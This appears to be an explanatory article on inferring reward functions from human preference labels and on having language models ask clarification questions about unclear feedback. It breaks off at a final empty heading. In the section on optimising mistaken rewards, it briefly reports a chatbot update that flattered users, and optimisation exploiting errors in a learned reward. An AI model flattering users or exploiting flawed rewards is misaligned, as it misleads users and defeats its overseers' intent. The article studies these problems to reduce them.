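# Using a language model to ask clarification questions about unclear reward feedback

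## Reward feedback, and what a clarification question adds to it

Developers train many AI systems, including chatbots and robots, partly on people's judgements of their behaviour. A person might rate an answer, pick the better of two, correct a robot's movement or type a comment. These are all reward feedback, meaning evidence of what the person wants. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice back to the 1990s, when an agent learned from advice written in a programming language. Numerical rewards from people followed in the 2000s, and then comparisons, which are easier for people to give but each carry less information. The work on comparisons led to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers now use to adjust language models to people's preferences.

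People give feedback that is mistaken, contradictory or ambiguous. One remedy is to collect more feedback. Another is to have a language model ask the person a clarification question about feedback they have already given. The answer can help establish what the person wanted. How much the question could add depends on how much the feedback reveals without it.

### From choices to a reward function

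A reward function is a rule that gives each behaviour a score for how well it serves what the person wants. Nobody can observe it directly. Software has to infer it from labels, which are single recorded pieces of reward feedback, usually a choice of A over B. A common simplification is to list some features, meaning measurable aspects of behaviour, and to treat the reward as their weighted sum:

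r(A) = w₁φ₁(A) + w₂φ₂(A) + …

Here φ₁(A) is the amount of the first feature in behaviour A, and w₁ is its weight. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this form for a simulated robot arm that carries a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. The features include the distance to the laptop, the distance to the person and how upright the cup stays. The robot has to learn the weights. A large positive weight on distance to the person means the user cares a lot about keeping the arm away from the person. The choice of features matters as much as the weights, because the weights can't express a preference about something that isn't among the features.

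People do not always pick the option with the higher reward, so the inference also needs a model of how they choose. The predominant one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, write it in the form that is standard for reward learning:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably a person picks the option with the higher reward. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), a person with β = 0 chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity the person always takes the best option. With β = 1, the better option has a 73% chance of being chosen when the reward gap is 1 and a 95% chance when the gap is 3, so the model predicts more mistakes when the rewards are close. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers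 a formal justification for this model. Among all the patterns of choice that reach a given average reward, this one adds no further assumptions about the person.

Under this formula, choice probabilities depend only on differences in reward, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Doubling β and halving every reward also leaves the probabilities the same, so choices alone can't separate β from the scale of the rewards. This is why estimating β requires a known reward function to calibrate against, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. In practice, designers usually fix a value for β.

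That is riskier than it looks, because overestimating β is particularly harmful, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found by theory and experiment. Horter and colleagues object to using one value for every label, since a fixed β treats all departures from the reward as uniform noise, whereas cognitive biases push judgements in a particular direction. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that inferring people's values accurately requires richer models of bounded rationality. The 2023 survey also describes a cruder alternative, which is to assume that the person answers at random in a fixed share of cases, whatever the options.

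A choice model gives the probability of the observed choices under each candidate reward function. Bayes' rule multiplies that probability by the candidate's prior probability, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. The results are the posterior probabilities.

### A user with two labels

Suppose a user chooses between a short and a long summary of each document, and picks the short one for an email and the long one for a report. We consider three hypotheses about the reward: the user always wants short summaries (H1), always wants long ones (H2), or wants short ones for emails and long ones for reports (H3). H1 and H2 are simpler, so they each get a prior of 0.4, and H3 gets 0.2. Each choice matches the user's true preference with probability 0.8, which means that β times the reward gap is about 1.39 in the Bradley–Terry formula.

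| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of "short" for the email | Chance of "long" for the report | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: always short | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.064 | 0.25 |
| H2: always long | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.064 | 0.25 |
| H3: short for emails, long for reports | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.128 | 0.50 |

The products add up to 0.256, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. H3 went from least likely to most likely because it is the only hypothesis under which the user chose correctly both times. Hypotheses under which the user chose wrongly once still have half of the probability. If H1 is true, the report label is noisy feedback, meaning that the same person would label the same case differently if they judged it again. The pair of labels is also ambiguous feedback, because it is compatible with several reward functions.

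The result depends heavily on the assumed reliability of 0.8. If the designer assumes 0.95, the same two labels raise the probability of H3 to 0.83. At 0.6, they raise it only to 0.27, below H1 and H2. A designer who assumes 0.95 when the user's actual reliability is 0.6 will be confident in H3 on evidence that barely supports it.

All of this assumes that someone thought of H3. Suppose instead that the reward function's only feature is length. If the difference in length is the same in both pairs, the email label pushes the weight on length down by as much as the report label pushes it up, so the best-fitting weight is zero. Length then has no effect on the fitted reward, even though the user may have cared about it both times.

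More labels of the same kind would not fix this. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training finds the reward function in the chosen family that most closely matches the observed choice probabilities. If H3 is true and emails and reports are equally common, that function gives length no weight, however many labels are collected. If 70% of the comparisons concern emails, short summaries win 62% of the time, and the fitted weight favours short summaries for both emails and reports.

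Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning information that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that when comparison pairs are picked uniformly at random, standard preference learning ranks options by their average chance of beating the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. In their hypothetical example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, so the students who need it are less likely to hear about it.

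Conflicting preferences may have a worse effect than a weight of zero. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that in initial experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn spurious cues such as text format. In the summary example, if both chosen summaries happened to use bullet points, a model with a feature for bullet points could attribute the user's choices to that feature.

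### When a system optimises a mistaken reward

An error in a reward function does limited damage while the function only describes past choices, but it can do more once training uses the function as a target. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that accuracy on average offers little protection because optimisation can concentrate on the outputs where the learned reward is least accurate, turning a modest estimation error into a large loss.

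Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how far extra labels help. They used a large reward model in place of a person to supply up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these, then generated many answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest learned score. Earlier work in the same kind of set-up had found that the true reward rises and then falls as optimisation gets stronger. Aouad and colleagues found that its peak grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, that term grows by a factor of only about 1.4. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact curve. The result is a reason to doubt that more labels of the same kind will be enough. However, the researchers fixed the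 pairs in advance and did not test whether clarification questions would do better.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A thumbs-up does not show whether the user liked an answer because it was right or because it took their side. OpenAI thought that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, so the ratings were probably one cause among several.

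In the other case, a reward meant for one setting affected others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets in an audit, this reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Such mentions then rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. The company had designed this reward deliberately rather than inferring it from users' choices between answers, but the spread still suggests that a mistake about emails could affect other kinds of answers.

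### Asking about a choice already made

A label records which option won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) criticizes Bradley–Terry training because the label does not capture which dimensions decided the choice or how much each one mattered, so the model has to rely on patterns across many similar samples. A clarification question after unclear feedback is meant to find the missing reason by distinguishing between the possible explanations of that feedback.

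A preference query instead shows the person two more behaviours to choose between. Suppose that the user in the example compares summaries for a second email and again picks the short one. The posterior moves to 0.31 for H1, 0.08 for H2 and 0.62 for H3. H2 is now less likely, but H3 is still exactly twice as likely as H1, because both predict a short summary for an email. To separate H1 from H3, the user has to compare summaries of another report. If the user judges one more email and one more report, and chooses as before, the probability of H3 reaches 0.8.

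With a clarification question, the model could ask directly: "You chose the short summary for the email and the long one for the report. Should the length depend on what the summary is for?" A "yes" favours H3 over H1 and H2. A "no" leaves H1 and H2 equally likely and implies that one of the earlier choices was a mistake. The answer can also reveal a reason that no hypothesis covers, perhaps that only the long summary included the figures. Preference queries still have the advantage that they take little effort to answer and their replies fit the existing Bradley–Terry formula, whereas an answer in words needs its own model.

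Much of the research on clarification questions deals with unclear requests rather than unclear feedback, so the system has not yet done anything for the person to judge. "Summarise this" might prompt the question "For an email or for a report?" *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) studies dialogues in which a description may fit more than one thing and the system can ask before it settles on one. The experimenters know the correct referent and can check the outcome against it. In the formal model of *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), the agent may ask questions before acting, and the user may correct it after a wrong action. Like much of the literature, the paper uses "clarification question" for the questions before acting.

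Findings about unclear requests are useful mainly for deciding how to ask about reward feedback, and much less for judging whether the inferred reward improved. A question about an unclear request only has to establish what the system should do this time, whereas a question about reward feedback should improve a rule that will score many later behaviours. There may also be no correct answer to compare that rule with. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) has this problem with soft attributes, which are subjective qualities whose meaning depends on the user. Its questions are meant to bring out latent preferences, so there is no ground truth for validating a clarification, and what is ambiguous to one user may be clear to another.

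Before language models, robot-teaching systems could already ask which feature made one movement preferable to another. But somebody had to write the possible questions and answers beforehand, and the system couldn't use a reason that wasn't among them. A language model can write a question about the particular choice being made, and it can also turn a free-text reply into evidence about the weights. In *QuickLAP* (2025), one language model marks which features a remark concerns and another interprets what the remark implies about the user's preferences, with a confidence score that determines how much the remark counts. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) applies the idea to route planning, among other tasks. A user who picks one route can add that it looks safer and that driving time does not matter. A language model converts the comment into probabilities over the weights,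 and Bayes' rule combines these with the Bradley–Terry probabilities of the user's choices. Mahmud and colleagues keep the choices in the calculation because language models hallucinate and the weights they propose can be badly calibrated.

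## Finding out why the feedback is unclear

In the summary example, the user may have made a mistake or may want different lengths for different purposes. Unclear feedback can have other causes, and a question helps with only some of them. If the user clicked the wrong button, showing them the comparison again is simpler than asking for a reason. If two users want different things, questions can reveal the disagreement but won't produce one reward function that suits both.

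The table lists eight causes. Experiments support some of the signs, and the rest follow from how choice models work. Several causes can produce the same label, so a sign makes a cause more likely without proving it.

| Cause | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One choice goes against a strong pattern and changes when the person sees the pair again | Repeat the comparison |
| Near-tie | The options are similar in every feature, and the person hesitates, skips or says "slightly better" | Tie label |
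| Aspect the person did not attend to | A feature that should matter varies widely in the behaviour they demonstrate | Question that names the feature |
| Preference that depends on context | Choices reverse between contexts but agree within each one | Question about the context, then a new feature for it |
| Changed criteria | Later choices contradict earlier ones but agree with each other | Question about the current standard, then a repeat of some early comparisons |
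| Conflict between aims | Each option is much better in one respect and much worse in another | Question about the trade-off |
| Disagreement between people | People repeat their own choices but differ from each other | Separate models |
| Feature missing from the reward model | The person repeats choices that the model keeps predicting wrongly | New feature, with a question if nobody knows what it is |

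### Slips and near-ties

Suppose that someone's earlier choices suggest only a 20% chance that they prefer B to A, and they then pick B. If their choices match their preferences 80% of the time, that chance rises to 50%. If they are asked again, picking B would raise it to 80%, while picking A would return it to 20%. Repeating the question is therefore an easy way to check for a slip, provided that a second mistake would be independent of the first. It can show whether the choice is stable, but not why the person made it.

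Software can sometimes find wrong labels without asking anyone about them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the company Skywork AI filtered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and discarded about 14 million. It then reversed labels in the discarded pool and added those comparisons to the training data for its best reward model. The model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing the labels would probably not have helped if the discarded pairs had all been near-ties. But language models produced many of the labels in public datasets, so we can't infer much from the result about how often people make labeling mistakes. The company also did not check the reversed labels thoroughly.

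In a near-tie, by contrast, neither choice is a mistake. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short movements by simulated robots whose true rewards the researchers knew. When the gap in reward was larger, people more often gave a clear answer and more often agreed with the true reward, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If people have to choose when the gap is very small, their choice is close to random, but the dataset records it as a preference. A tie label avoids this and still provides evidence that the two rewards are close.

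Asking for a reason is a poor remedy here. The person may not have one, and because people have limited insight into their own choices, they may give one anyway.

### What a retest shows

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how stable such choices are. Participants compared two answers to a query from their own ChatGPT history. A language model had written both answers, one with access to facts about the participant and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%).

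| First answer | Same side three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The stated strength of a preference may therefore help identify near-ties, but with so few comparisons, the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance.

Agreement of 68% does not mean that 32% of the labels were wrong. Let e be the probability that a person picks the option they like less. They choose the same side twice if they are right both times or wrong both times:

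(1 − e)² + e² = 0.68

The solution is e = 0.2, since 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. This error rate happens to match the 0.8 reliability in the earlier email and report example. The same calculation gives an error rate of 15% for "much better" and 29% for "slightly better". The overall rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 31% because of sampling error alone.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and preferences are stable, and either assumption may be wrong. Someone who remembers their first choice may repeat it, and someone who always mistakes the longer answer for the better one will make the same error both times. In these cases people's two choices match more often than they would if errors were independent, so the true error rate is above 20%. But if a participant's preference changed over the three days, the calculation counts the change as an error and the estimate is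 too high.

The 20% error rate also depends on every comparison being equally hard. If participants chose at random on 64% of the pairs and never changed their minds about the other 36%, agreement would still be 68%, but an error rate of 20% would describe neither group. The pairs in the first group would need tie labels, while the labels in the second would need no correction.

The count also seems to include repeat answers of "about the same" as changes of side. If eight of the 24 changes were such answers, agreement among the remaining 67 pairs would be 76%, which implies an error rate of 14%.

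Because the "slightly better" labels were unstable, the researchers tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs labeled "much better", out of 673 with a stated preference. The model predicted 72.8% of these choices, which the paper describes as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. But a model could exceed the retest rate. If the labels contain 15% independent errors, a model that perfectly predicted everyone's true preferences would match 85% of them. The gap between 72.8% and 85% may be due to something the model has not learned, and a clarification question could help identify it.

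### An aspect the person did not attend to

Someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass the laptop at varying distances. The demonstrations then don't show whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe this problem by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

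P(movement) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)

If the second feature has no visible effect on the demonstrations, the person may not care about it (w₂ = 0) or may not have attended to it (β₂ = 0). Only the product of w₂ and β₂ affects the movements, so more demonstrations given with the same pattern of attention cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The method looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they attend to it. A wide spread for one feature may be normal for another, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to different sets of features, and record how much each feature varies with and without attention. The software then measures the variance of each feature in the real demonstrations and uses Bayes' rule to compare every possible set of neglected features. For example, the observed spread in laptop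 distance might be nine times as likely without attention as with it. If neglect and attention were equally likely beforehand, the probability of neglect is now 0.9. The software multiplies the evidence from different features as if their variances were independent, although the researchers acknowledge that features are often correlated.

Irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table, also vary widely. Before looking at the variances, the software uses a language model to judge which features a typical person would consider necessary, and drops the others. This saves the person from pointless questions, but the robot will never ask about a feature that the language model wrongly excludes. The robot then names the neglected feature, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations.

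Merker and colleagues tested the detection with simulated people, who gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features and then up to five more in response to requests. When they had neglected one feature, whichever it was, requests based on the detection led to better estimates of the reward than requests about random features. When they had neglected two, the size of the advantage depended on which two. The simulated people followed the same choice model that had produced the reference variances, so detection was probably easier than it would be with real people.

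A study with 12 people and a real robot arm tested whether naming the feature helps. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study did not test detection. The learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the feature, and got worse by 0.018 when it gave no guidance. In a third condition, the robot showed the movement it had learned so far, and participants often misidentified what was wrong with it. The benefit of naming the feature depended on also giving the learning algorithm information about what participants had been attending to. Without that adjustment, the reward got worse by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature.

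In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues use the detected features to pick preference queries, but detecting those features still requires demonstrations, in which the person produces the behaviour. With labels, the nearest equivalent would be to find pairs that differ mainly in one feature and check whether the person's choices depend on that feature. Choices that look random on those pairs could again mean either indifference or inattention, so it is worth asking the person which it is.

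### Preferences that vary with context or time

A preference that depends on context looks inconsistent until someone sorts the choices by that context. A few labels per context can be enough to distinguish such a preference from random error. A user who always wants short summaries, but chooses wrongly 20% of the time, would have less than a 1% chance of picking the long summary for three reports in a row.

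It is hard to know which context to sort by. A language model can suggest many, such as the topic, the recipient or the time of day, and some will fit by accident. With four labels, an irrelevant yes-or-no attribute has a one in eight chance of lining up perfectly with the user's choices, so we would expect two or three out of twenty such attributes to do so. Asking a clarification question can check a suggested context much faster than collecting more labels. If the user confirms it, the reward function needs a new feature, for example one that measures length only when the document is a report.

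Sorting the choices by date can reveal that the criteria have changed. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this problem criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a small qualitative study of people grading language model outputs. People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list in advance.

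An early label may be correct by a standard the person has since dropped. Random errors should reverse choices in both directions, whereas drift should move them mostly one way, perhaps towards shorter summaries. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports how many choices changed on retest but not whether they moved in a common direction, so its results can't distinguish drift from random error. If drift seems likely, the model can ask the person whether the old standard still applies. If it doesn't, repeating a few of the early comparisons will show how many of the old labels need replacing.

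### Conflicts between aims and between people

Near-ties and conflicts between aims can produce the same labels. With two features, the gap in reward is:

r(A) − r(B) = w₁(φ₁(A) − φ₁(B)) + w₂(φ₂(A) − φ₂(B))

If the two terms are 0.2 and −0.1, the options barely differ. If they are 3.0 and −2.9, one movement might keep the coffee much further from the laptop while passing much closer to a person. The total is 0.1 in both cases, so with β = 1 the model gives A a 52% chance. To tell these cases apart, a designer has to look at the separate features as well as the total.

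The remedies differ because a conflict contains more information. Even a tie label on the second pair would show roughly how much distance from the laptop the user would give up for distance from a person. The language model can ask about that tradeoff directly. Some users may not have a settled answer, and then the ratio of the two weights in the reward function should stay uncertain.

Disagreement between people looks like noise in a dataset that does not record who gave each label. To tell the two apart, designers need to know who gave each label and have some people judge the same pair twice. If people repeat their own choices but differ from each other, designers can fit separate reward functions for individuals or groups. *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests personalised or context-dependent reward models as future work, since a single model may not capture conflicting preferences.

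Skywork AI also used language models to tag comparisons by how objective and how controversial they were. The right response to a disagreement depends on whether the question is objective. If two people disagree about which answer to a maths problem is correct, at least one is wrong and somebody should check the answer, but if they disagree about tone, both labels may be accurate. The paper cites concurrent research in which more data improved models of objective preferences but not of subjective ones.

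The company's experiments with human labellers point to another source of bad labels, which is a lack of information. It started from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0 and added comparisons that people had checked under three sets of conditions:

| What the labellers had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also tags and a written guideline for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
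| The full protocol, including search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Differences between the three sets of comparisons could account for up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may not be real. The last gain is large enough to suggest that labellers often lacked facts that would have changed their choice. Asking them what they wanted would not have supplied those facts. Language models also could not replace the labellers. In a separate experiment, filtering by language models alone added only 0.1 points, while filtering by people left the reward model 2.3 points above its starting score.

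The guidelines may also have hidden some disagreement, because they specified which qualities labellers should favour. Skywork AI acknowledges that its protocol may not capture minority preferences.

### A feature missing from the reward model

When a person keeps making a choice that the reward model predicts wrongly, the model may lack the feature that matters to them. Averages can hide this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, when the language models had ordinary instructions about using personal facts, participants preferred the answer with those facts in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without them in 41.9%. The preference depended on which model had written the pair, although participants did not see this. They favoured the personalised answer when it was GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 5, but favoured the other answer by 59.5% to 30.7% when it was Gemini 3.1 Pro. A feature that records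 only whether an answer used personal facts would therefore miss something about how it used them.

To find better features, the researchers gave a language model ten labelled comparisons at a time and had it propose reasons for the choices. In one run, merging the duplicates left 12 features. Nine described general properties of the answers, such as length and headings, and three concerned personal facts, including whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. A model with only the general features predicted 67.0% of choices. Adding the other three raised this to 72.8%, about 17 more of the 291 pairs.

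The language model was much worse at judging how much each feature mattered. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 the list of criteria and had it predict the choices itself, it was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 55.0% for always picking the answer without personal facts. A list of plausible features is therefore a good source of questions, but people still have to supply the weights.

Asking a clarification question might show why a participant preferred one answer to another. One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day and received two answers. One answer scheduled the work around noon because the participant was usually most productive then. The other used no personal facts, and it also included a final rehearsal and spare time the next morning. The participant rated the second answer "much better" but left no comment, so the rating could reflect a dislike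 of the personal assumption or a liking for the fuller plan.

### Choosing comparisons that people can answer

Designers can also try to prevent unclear feedback by showing people only comparisons they are likely to find easy. Mu and colleagues take this approach with CLARIFY, which uses a fixed collection of recorded robot movements. People compare short segments and can skip a pair if they can't tell which is better.

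A neural network assigns each segment a position in an abstract space. Training moves two segments apart if the person could choose between them, and closer together if the person skipped the pair. It also moves preferred segments near other preferred segments, and rejected ones near other rejected ones. The distance between two new segments then helps predict whether a person can choose between them. CLARIFY favours pairs at distances where clear answers have outnumbered skips. From the pairs that remain, it selects those on which several reward models disagree most.

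The main test used nine simulated tasks and a program that skipped a pair whenever the true rewards were too close. Compared with five other methods, CLARIFY had the best average result on all nine tasks when the range for skipping was narrower, and on eight when it was wider. On a dial-turning task, the program could answer 76% of CLARIFY's comparisons but only 32% of those from OPRL, which selects pairs by disagreement between reward models alone. The robot that learned from CLARIFY's comparisons succeeded 77.5% of the time, about as often as one trained on the true reward. On a box-closing task, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 95% for training on the true reward and 8% for the next best method.

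With human labellers, the researchers compared CLARIFY and OPRL on a walking task, in three runs of 100 labels each:

| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons people could answer | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that matched the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Reward earned after training | 421 | 266 |

These results are good evidence that easier comparisons can produce better labels and, from the same number of labels, better behaviour. But selecting only for ease can make behaviour worse. When Mu and colleagues picked the pairs that looked clearest, success at turning the dial fell from 77.5% to 61%, and success on a second task fell from 68% to 49%. They think the selected pairs were too similar to each other.

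CLARIFY calls a comparison ambiguous when people struggle to answer it. This difficulty is closer to what causes noisy feedback. Even an easy choice can give ambiguous feedback, because the label doesn't record why the person made it.

Avoiding hard cases loses information, particularly about conflicts between aims. The program in the main test skipped pairs based on the total gap in reward, so it treated near-ties and conflicts alike. CLARIFY uses the skipped pairs to position the segments but not to fit the reward function. If one movement keeps the coffee further from both the laptop and the person, every reward function that values both distances predicts the same choice, so the label doesn't show which distance matters more. Only pairs that trade one distance against the other can show that, and a robot that has to pass between the laptop and the person needs that information.

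## Choosing what the question should be about

Finding a likely cause of unclear feedback narrows the choice of question but often doesn't settle it. In the summary example, the model could ask about the context, the user's general taste in length, or either label. Every question takes the user's time, so it helps to pick the one whose answer would reveal the most.

### What a question can target

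| Target | Sample question | What the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a feature matters | "Do you care how close the arm passes to the laptop?" | Whether the weight is zero |
| Its weight against another feature | "Would you accept a longer summary if it included the figures?" | The ratio of two weights |
| A threshold | "How long can an email summary be before it is too long?" | The point at which a feature starts to count |
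| The context in which a preference holds | "Does the right length depend on where the summary is used?" | Whether the feature needs to include the context |
| Whether the label was meant | "You picked the long summary for this report. Is that the one you wanted?" | The probability that the label was a slip |
| An aspect with no feature | "What made the long summary better for the report?" | The list of features |

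A threshold takes extra work to use because a weighted sum of simple features can't express it. If the feature is the number of words, every extra word lowers the reward by the same amount. When a user says that an email summary should stay under 100 words, the designer has to replace that feature with one that counts only the words beyond 100.

Questions about context can conflate how much a feature matters in a given situation with how much the person cares about it. Someone may always value safety over speed, yet want a robot to keep away from the stove only when the stove is hot. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) separates the two by showing a person two situations and asking in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. If the stove is off in both, the person can answer that the situations are equivalent, however far the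 robot is from the stove in each. The method uses these answers to train a context-adjusted version of the feature, then uses ordinary preference queries to set the weights.

With simulated users, this method needed a tenth as many preference queries as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. That count seems to exclude the queries used to train the features beforehand, which numbered 100 in one experiment. In a study with 12 people, participants taught the robot their own context-dependent preferences.

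When a feature is missing, the designer can't list the possible answers in advance. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes how a language model can use a remark about such a feature, although the user offers the remark as a correction, not in answer to a question. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model can add a feature for the laptop, broaden it to all electronics and remove features that no longer seem relevant. In a simulated navigation test, a method that could only add features earned the full normalised reward of 1.00 when a feature was missing, but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. After a robot learns about a new feature, it may therefore be worth having it ask how far the feature extends, for example "Just the laptop, or anything electronic?"

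### Early questions about features

People who are learning a task ask mostly about features. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) showed 12 people videos of four simple tasks and had them ask questions before performing the tasks. Each person asked roughly 41 questions, and 82% of these were about a feature. Only 28% of the feature questions were about whether something mattered. Most of the others were about which values were allowed, for example whether the top layer of a mock sandwich had to be green.

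In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour and to add salt, then answered scripted questions from it. Thirteen thought the feature questions were the smartest. Ten found it easiest to say whether a whole movement was correct, but the differences in ease were not statistically significant. The robot always asked the same type of question about a given task, and no learning algorithm used the answers. The results therefore show how people reacted to the questions, but not which ones would have taught the robot more.

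The experiment also showed that a yes-or-no answer can leave out important conditions. One participant told the robot "yes", then explained in the questionnaire that this would only work with a full box of cereal. Some participants doubted that the robot would understand a longer answer. A language model can use such a qualification if the question lets the person give one.

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, introduced feature questions to reward learning. They showed people two ways for a car to drive and asked which one they preferred, then which of seven features was most responsible for the preference. They assumed that people tend to name the feature with the largest product of weight and difference between the options. Someone might therefore name speed because the options differed greatly in speed, even if they cared more about the car staying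 in its lane.

Ten students answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with an added feature question. The researchers learned a reward function from each set and had the students compare the resulting driving in ten new situations. The students chose the driving learned with feature questions 74% of the time. A two-part query takes more effort than a plain comparison, so the advantage for a given amount of the user's time was probably smaller.

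Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also draw conclusions from what people leave out. If someone prefers one mushroom to another and mentions only colour and shape, the software infers that weight did not matter. It then swaps the two mushrooms' weights and adds the new pair to the training data with the same preference label. This produces more training data from a single answer, but a person may leave out a feature because they did not think of it. The software would then wrongly infer that the feature did not matter and repeat the mistake across the new labels.

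### Measuring how much an answer would tell

Expected information gain puts different questions on one scale. It is the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, that an answer should bring. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. For hypotheses with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty, also called entropy, is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

In the summary example, the probabilities after the two labels are 0.25 for "always short" (H1), 0.25 for "always long" (H2) and 0.5 for "short for emails, long for reports" (H3), so the entropy is 1.5 bits.

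Suppose the model asks "Does the right length depend on where the summary is used?" and the user answers correctly 90% of the time. A "yes" then has a probability of 0.9 under H3 and 0.1 under H1 or H2, which makes "yes" and "no" equally likely overall. After a "yes", the probability of H3 is 0.9 and the remaining uncertainty is 0.57 bits. After a "no", H1 and H2 each have a probability of 0.45, and the remaining uncertainty is 1.37 bits. The average is 0.969 bits, so the expected information gain is 1.5 − 0.969 = 0.531 bits. Most of this gain comes from the "yes", because a "no" doesn't separate H1 from H2.

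Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, rewrite the same quantity in a form that is easier to interpret:

expected information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the reward function)

The first term measures how hard it is for the software to predict the answer, and the second measures how unsure the person would be when giving it. The table applies the formula to three ways of continuing the example. As before, answers in words are 90% reliable and choices are 80% reliable.

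| Next step | Software's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does the right length depend on where the summary is used?" | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| "Do you generally prefer short summaries?" | 1.000 | 0.734 | 0.266 |
| One more report comparison | 0.934 | 0.722 | 0.212 |

The answers to the two questions in words are equally hard for the software to predict. The second question provides half as much information because a user who wants different lengths for different purposes has no good answer to it. The calculation treats that user's reply as random, but a model that treated it as accurate could become more confident in the wrong hypothesis.

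One more email comparison would also provide 0.212 bits of information. Comparing summaries of both another email and another report would provide 0.417 bits, still less than the single question about context.

This ranking depends on how reliable the answers are. If answers in words are only 80% reliable, as the choices are, the context question provides 0.278 bits, which is still more than another comparison would. Below about 76% reliability, it provides less. Designers should therefore measure this reliability before relying on the ranking.

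Expected information gain also covers only the hypotheses on the list, so it doesn't count the chance that "What made the long summary better for the report?" will uncover a reason nobody thought of. A rough correction is to reserve some probability for an unlisted reason. If that probability is 20% and answers are again 90% reliable, asking whether anything besides length decided the choice would provide 0.358 bits about whether such a reason exists. The calculation still doesn't measure how useful the reason itself would be, or whether an answer would improve later decisions. Value of information measures that improvement.

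Researchers have also used information gain to train language models to ask about unclear requests. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a question earns a higher reward if the user's reply makes a fixed reference model more confident in the correct final answer. The replies come from a simulated user who knows the true intent. This measure requires a known correct answer, whereas expected information gain needs only the candidate reward functions and an estimate of how the person would answer if each were correct.

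### Questions that people can answer

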